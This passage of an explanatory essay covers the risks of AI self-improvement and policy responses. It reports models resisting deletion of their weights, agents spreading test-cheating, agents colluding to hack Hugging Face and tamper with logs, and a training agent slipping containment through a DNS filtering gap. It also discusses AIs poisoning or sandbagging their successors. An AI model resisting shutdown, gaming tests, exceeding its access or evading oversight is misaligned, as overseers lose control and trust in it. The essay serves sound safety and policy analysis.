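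Suppose the successor also acts only on proofs but is much better at finding them. The first AI can't check all the successor's actions in advance, so it has to prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. If both use the same rules of proof, the first AI must in effect prove that its own rules can be trusted.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. For a system of rules *T* that is strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic, and any statement *S*,

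if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* proves *S*

So *T* can prove that a statement is true if *T* proves it only when *T* can already prove the statement itself. If *T* could prove this about every statement, it could prove everything, including falsehoods. The AI could safely approve a successor with weaker rules, but the next successor would need weaker rules still, which is the opposite of what self-improvement requires. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle, but no satisfactory method for an AI that has to deal with uncertainty.

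AI companies test their models instead of proving things about them, so Löb's theorem won't stop them from building successors. But testing has a similar weakness, because a developer can test only some situations, and a more capable successor will face others that the developer never thought of.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 as "subliminal learning". *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes a repeat of part of that work. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed badly formatted answers and used 10,000 of the rest to train a "student" that started as a copy of the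 same original model. The student often named the teacher's favourite animal as its own, although this training data contained only numbers. Cloud's team had found that misalignment could also spread this way, and that code and written reasoning could transmit traits too.

The effect can be large. A student model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians when it was trained on number sequences from an ordinary model, but in about 78% when the sequences came from a teacher that had been told to love Trump. Filtering the data more carefully might not help, because a statistical test could barely tell one teacher's sequences from an ordinary model's.

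But subliminal learning doesn't always happen. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models, and some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. The teacher and student usually need to share an origin. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that a preference for cats, dogs or tigers didn't transfer in either direction between two unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In its experiments, the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. A successor trained from scratch with a new design is therefore probably at less risk than one that starts as a copy of its predecessor.

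Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the experiment to ten generations. They trained three copies of a model to love owls and started a separate chain from each. In every generation, a fresh copy of the original model trained only on numbers its predecessor had generated. The three teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their first students did so 56% of the time, and the tenth generation 21% of the time. After the first generation, the rate fell on average by about a tenth of its previous value with each generation.

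When the researchers removed the standard instructions that had accompanied every question in training, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers. Yet its internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. When the researchers added this shift to the original model, which had never had the trait, that model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, even without the standard instructions.

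The chains show two ways control could weaken. A trait that developers wanted could fade over the generations, as the love of owls did, or an unwanted trait could survive without showing up in a test. The exact rates mean little. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because they produced plenty of usable numbers, and a love of owls is much simpler than a goal.

### An AI that shapes its successors on purpose

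The teachers in these experiments weren't trying to influence their students, but a misaligned AI that did much of a company's research might. It could add training examples that favour its own goals, weaken a test that would reveal them, or give high marks to the wrong answers. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors in ways like these. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions studies in which seemingly unrelated data passed on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger.

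An AI might favour successors like itself without being hostile to people. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models to give a particular answer about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its whole model family. The training examples contained no wishes or intentions, but models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights. Given control over a successor, models trained to identify with something that could exist in several places at once tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves. The models were responding to written scenarios, so we can't assume they would act the same way in a real research project. But the study shows that training on 1,200 short, harmless-looking exchanges can change what a model tries to preserve.

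### Cheating that spreads between agents

A company that automates its research will use many AI agents at once, and they may learn bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete.

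In the main set of experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted". Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the shared record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A warning from an honest agent helped a great deal if it came before the cheat was accepted, but much less afterwards.

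The habit could also carry over to a new problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared. That is mildly encouraging for a chain of successors, although Vaid didn't train any new models on the agents' work. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So cheating doesn't always spread, but a company can't rule it out by testing each agent alone.

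### What people stop noticing

People could catch many of these problems if they stayed closely involved, but Chan and colleagues expect automation to take away both researchers' chances to notice faults and the expertise they need to recognise them. One employee quoted by Anthropic hadn't written any code for about five months. Another, describing days when everything broke, said "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company, which creates pressure to review less of it. Recent models are also becoming harder to oversee.

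Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposed that an AI should have to raise human intelligence to its own level before each new round of self-improvement. People could then always understand what they were overseeing. But nobody knows how to do this, and a company that waited for it would fall behind competitors that didn't wait.

Large jumps in ability would make oversight harder still. Ord points out that they remove the chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate ability. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. People found out and could study what went wrong. If developers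 had jumped straight to a far more capable model, the first attempt of this kind might have gone undetected.

### Could each AI help to align the next?

The most hopeful reply is that better AI will also be better at alignment research. A chain of small steps may even be safer than one large step, because each AI has to check a successor only slightly more capable than itself. There is some evidence for this. AI agents have already beaten human researchers on one alignment problem, though their method made no clear difference on a full-sized model. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer recognised nearly every case of cheating even though it was the same model as many of the agents that cheated, so an AI can apparently be a good judge of behaviour it sometimes engages in itself.

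But those cheats were easy to recognise because the rule was explicit and the code was short. Judging whether a successor will stay honest in new situations is much harder, and a misaligned judge might deliberately give the wrong answer. Greater intelligence alone doesn't solve this. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that an AI that can change itself need not change in ways people would like. The reply works only if people can trust the first AI in the chain with alignment research and can check enough of its work to keep trusting the later ones.

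### Would a system that accepts correction stay that way?

Developers might not need to get an AI's goals exactly right if the AI lets them correct it. Paul Christiano has argued that such an AI would tend to pass this trait on, because if it wants its developers to stay in charge, it would also want its successor to keep them in charge. It would report its own flaws and help fix them, so small errors would shrink over the generations.

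This is a good reason to aim for an AI that accepts correction, but the trait may not last. In Hao and Ho's study, statements about what a model is were enough to change which corrections it resisted. Willingness to accept correction could likewise change as a side effect of training meant for something else. Even an AI that accepts correction may build a flawed successor if neither it nor its developers notice the flaw.

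### Would a misaligned AI refuse to build its successor?

Salib argues that a misaligned AI would face the same danger as people do when it builds a more capable AI. Suppose an AI has learned to value bending metal into paper clips. It builds a more capable successor and rewards it for making paper clips, but the successor discovers that casting them is faster and comes to value casting. The first AI wouldn't have built the successor if it had foreseen that the two would compete for the world's metal.

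Whether an AI would hesitate depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, understand the danger and align a successor with its own goals. Salib expects it to understand the danger first and solve alignment last, because alignment is the hardest. AI progress would then pause at around human level, at least if the AI could decide.

An AI that objects to building a successor may be unable to prevent it. Developers decide what to build, and a modest AI that they can replace is in a poor position to refuse. Today's models can explain the danger of misaligned successors when asked, yet they help to build new models every day. A more capable AI could secretly do poor work to delay its successor, but then its developers would already have lost some control over it. Salib also thinks AIs could cooperate to resist self-improvement even when competition pushed them towards it, but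 that would also involve a loss of control, on a larger scale.

An AI could also improve in ways that hardly threaten its goals, such as running faster or making more copies of itself. Salib replies that copies might compete if each cared only about what it achieved itself. Whether they would care only about that depends on what each copy counts as itself. Models that Hao and Ho had trained to identify with their goal agreed 95% of the time to let an identical system replace them, and 52% of the time when the replacement was an unrelated system.

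Hesitation would therefore be weak protection, though it might give people more time. It would also end once the AI learned to align a successor with its own goals, even if people had not learned to align AI with theirs.

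## Why speed itself is a danger, and what has been proposed

An intelligence explosion could end badly even if every AI in the chain does what its developer wants. Dangerous uses of AI might arrive before anyone has a defence against them, and whoever controls the leading AI might become too powerful for anyone else to stop.

### Threats that outpace defences

Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but once an attacker releases a virus, it spreads by copying itself. If cases double every week, one case becomes about a million in 20 weeks. A vaccine doesn't copy itself, so people have to make, deliver and inject every dose.

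Suppose it takes a year to design a dangerous virus, a year to design a vaccine against it, and another year to manufacture the vaccine and give it to people. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the attacker needs about five weeks instead of a year, but the defenders need a little over 13 months instead of two years, because manufacturing the vaccine and giving it to people still takes a year. The same speedup in design makes the attacker ten times as fast and the defenders less than twice as fast.

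Attackers and defenders should be more evenly matched in computer security, because both work mostly with software. Still, organisations can be slow to install fixes. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. According to Anthropic, cyber defence is already limited mainly by how fast flaws can be fixed, rather than how fast they can be found.

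Ord expects a similar imbalance between AI capabilities and everything meant to keep them safe, including deliberation inside companies. This seems right for anything that depends on committees, courts or elections. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and AI is progressing five times as fast as before, the law arrives after what would have been ten years of progress at the earlier pace.

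### How a lead of a few months could become decisive

Suppose a company six months ahead of its closest rival automates its research and then progresses ten times as fast. When the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made five years' worth of progress. The lead is still six months, but the gap in ability is ten times as large. Ord thinks this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The rival could in principle follow the same path six months behind, unless the leader uses those months to prevent it.

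Courts, competitors and foreign armies can restrain a powerful actor only as long as it can't vastly outthink them. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A few people with secret access to a far better AI might use it to manipulate key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that automates its main functions needs the cooperation of fewer people, such as officials and soldiers, who can refuse an illegal order. AI systems that always obey their owner would carry out that order, so making AI obedient does nothing to prevent this danger and could make it worse.

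The prospect of a decisive lead could itself cause a conflict. A state that expects to lose permanently if its rival takes that lead has a reason to threaten or attack beforehand, even if no intelligence explosion would ever have happened. Governments already treat the leading models as a matter of national security. In June 2026, according to the American think tank CFR, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The company had also reportedly placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

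### What could make these dangers smaller

AI may improve much faster than it changes the world. It could surpass people at mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses them at everything else, and new technologies need experiments, supply chains and often a regulator's approval. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election. So weapons that require new kinds of factories are unlikely to appear overnight. These delays offer less protection against a virus or a hacking tool, which takes little physical work to make, and they would also hold up vaccines.

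Rivals might also catch up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. A gap that small would make it harder for one company to dominate, although at ten times the usual pace, four months would bring as much progress as more than three years does now. Open models would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. Sharing AI widely therefore protects against concentrated power but can make it harder for defences to keep up, except where defence is easier than attack.

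Faster AI progress could also help with safety research and government decisions. It could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner, which is the main reason not to treat speed as purely a danger.

### Finding out whether it has begun

A company uses its best AI internally first, so an intelligence explosion could begin without outsiders noticing. In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues therefore propose that governments consider requiring frontier companies to report a standard set of figures. These could include how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising, and how the company divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI. The spending figures would help researchers estimate the returns to research effort, *r*. Governments could also require companies to report any incidents and how they oversee AI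 in high-stakes research decisions.

Ord suggests that companies also report their generation times, especially for main training runs and reinforcement learning. If a company's generation time fell from six months to three, then to six weeks, a regulator would know that each improvement could feed into the next much sooner, even if benchmark scores had not yet jumped. But Ord acknowledges that some improvement loops have no clear generations. A company that continually retrains one model could define a generation in a way that makes its loop look slow.

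Outsiders also need a way to check what companies report. Even METR, which Anthropic let in, could not publish much of its evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to accept resident auditors. They compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and to the federal agency that supervises national banks. A resident auditor could follow the research daily, and independent testers could evaluate a new model before the company's own researchers start using it. Tests before public release might come too late, because a company could use a model for months to build its successor without ever releasing the first model.

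### Limiting the pace

Chan et al. and Ord both suggest limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. For example, a regulator might allow a company's best model to gain at most five points a quarter on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a new model scored eight points higher, the company would have to hold it back until the next quarter and could use the time for safety tests. Ord also mentions enforced pauses at particular levels of ability, which would limit the waiting to when it matters most.

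Either rule needs a good measure of ability, and nobody has one. An AI's average score across many benchmarks could rise slowly while its skill at AI research, or at designing viruses, improved quickly. A company could also avoid the limit by testing its model badly.

Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring some automated research to take place in isolated environments, such as computers with no connection to outside networks. Isolation makes it harder for someone to steal a model's weights and for an AI to escape. It also makes research less convenient, because agents can't download software or look things up.

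Governments, companies and data-centre operators could agree in advance on who may halt a particular research job if something goes wrong, and how. Stopping one suspicious experiment costs far less than shutting down a whole data centre, so people are more likely to do it in time.

Other proposals would be useful even if nobody slowed down. Governments could write emergency plans for a loss of control or mass unemployment, and pay for better medicines against AI-enabled biological attacks. They could also guard against their own abuse of AI by requiring official AI systems to follow the law and giving citizens AI tools to detect and challenge unlawful uses.

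### OpenAI's September pause

An incident at OpenAI showed how isolation and halting can fail. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in a training run was learning to search the web. It was supposed to see only a stored, offline copy. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. In its safety case, a written argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not access the live internet.

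OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that this was the company's second halt in three months and that the first followed the Hugging Face attack.

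Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on October 24 that training had resumed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also has its strongest models continually test the containment. These are improvements, and the pause shows that a leading company can stop for a short time without losing its position. But OpenAI paused to fix a specific fault, and a pause to let society catch up would have no such obvious end point.

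### What companies have promised

Leading companies have written rules about what they will do if their AI becomes dangerously good at AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches this threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

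The speed test would come late, because at five times the old pace, 15 months' worth of progress would occur during the three months spent confirming that the threshold had been crossed. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

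Anthropic loosened its own rules in February 2026, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). It dropped its central promise, which was not to train any new model until it could be sure that its safeguards would be good enough. The new rules commit the company to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". But a promise to match rivals gives little protection if those rivals are careless.

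In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Building those tools is a much smaller step than slowing development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who is also one of Chan's co-authors.

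### Why an agreement would be hard to verify

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. An agreement can solve this only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping it.

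In its June 2026 report, Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown if several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would stop under the same terms and could verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic says it expects that it would then slow down or pause too. It argues that pausing alone would mostly change which company was in front.

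The report cites the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as evidence that rivals can verify agreements. But the inspection systems and trust behind such treaties took decades to build, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Better algorithms make hiding one even easier. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every four and a half months, a secret project could repeat today's largest training run a year from now with about a sixth of the computing power. Inspectors who looked only for very large data centres would gradually lose the ability to detect cheating.

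### Laws and diplomacy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

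SB 53 partly covers AI used inside companies, since large developers' frameworks must address catastrophic risks from internal use. But Chan and colleagues, who cite both laws, conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which indicators it must report. Incident reports are also a poor way to detect an intelligence explosion, because AI research could become ten times as fast while everything works as intended, leaving no incident to report.

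On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

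Disclosure and independent checks are close to what Chan and colleagues want. The principle of human control is vaguer, because a company could claim to satisfy it by having one person approve thousands of AI decisions a day. The compact would need support from the United States and China to have much effect. In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, but Trump ruled out slowing American companies down.

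### The case against slowing down

Condon reports that Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and meant to stay ahead. Anthropic itself acknowledges that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown only lets less careful developers catch up. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against a verified agreement. A country that races to increase its lead also gives its rivals more reason to act before the lead becomes decisive.

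Some critics think such an agreement will never happen. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who calls a slowdown "literally impossible" and doubts that Anthropic wants one. The AI researcher Gary Marcus likewise sees Anthropic's proposal as rhetoric ahead of its stock-market listing, according to Outlook Business. Their suspicion is reasonable, since the company published its warning within days of filing to go public and kept building more capable models. But the warning could still be true even if Anthropic profits from it, and many people who have signed similar warnings don't work for the company.

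The power to slow AI down can also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except the one it favours, which would create the concentration of power the rule was supposed to prevent. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of using safety rules to hold back its competitors, which Anthropic denies. Requirements that a trillion-dollar company can easily afford might well keep a smaller one out of the market.

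In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year, six million more people would die if it arrived a year later. But if the extra year reduced the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about eight million of the people alive today, on average. The dispute is therefore largely about how much safer a year's delay would make us, which nobody has measured.

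The intelligence explosion may also never come, and in that case some proposals would burden research far more than others. Reporting takes fairly little effort, and the figures would help to show whether the worry was justified. A speed limit set well above today's pace would impose almost no burden if progress never reached it. Isolated computers and resident auditors would slow research from the first day, so the case for requiring them everywhere depends much more on how likely an explosion is.
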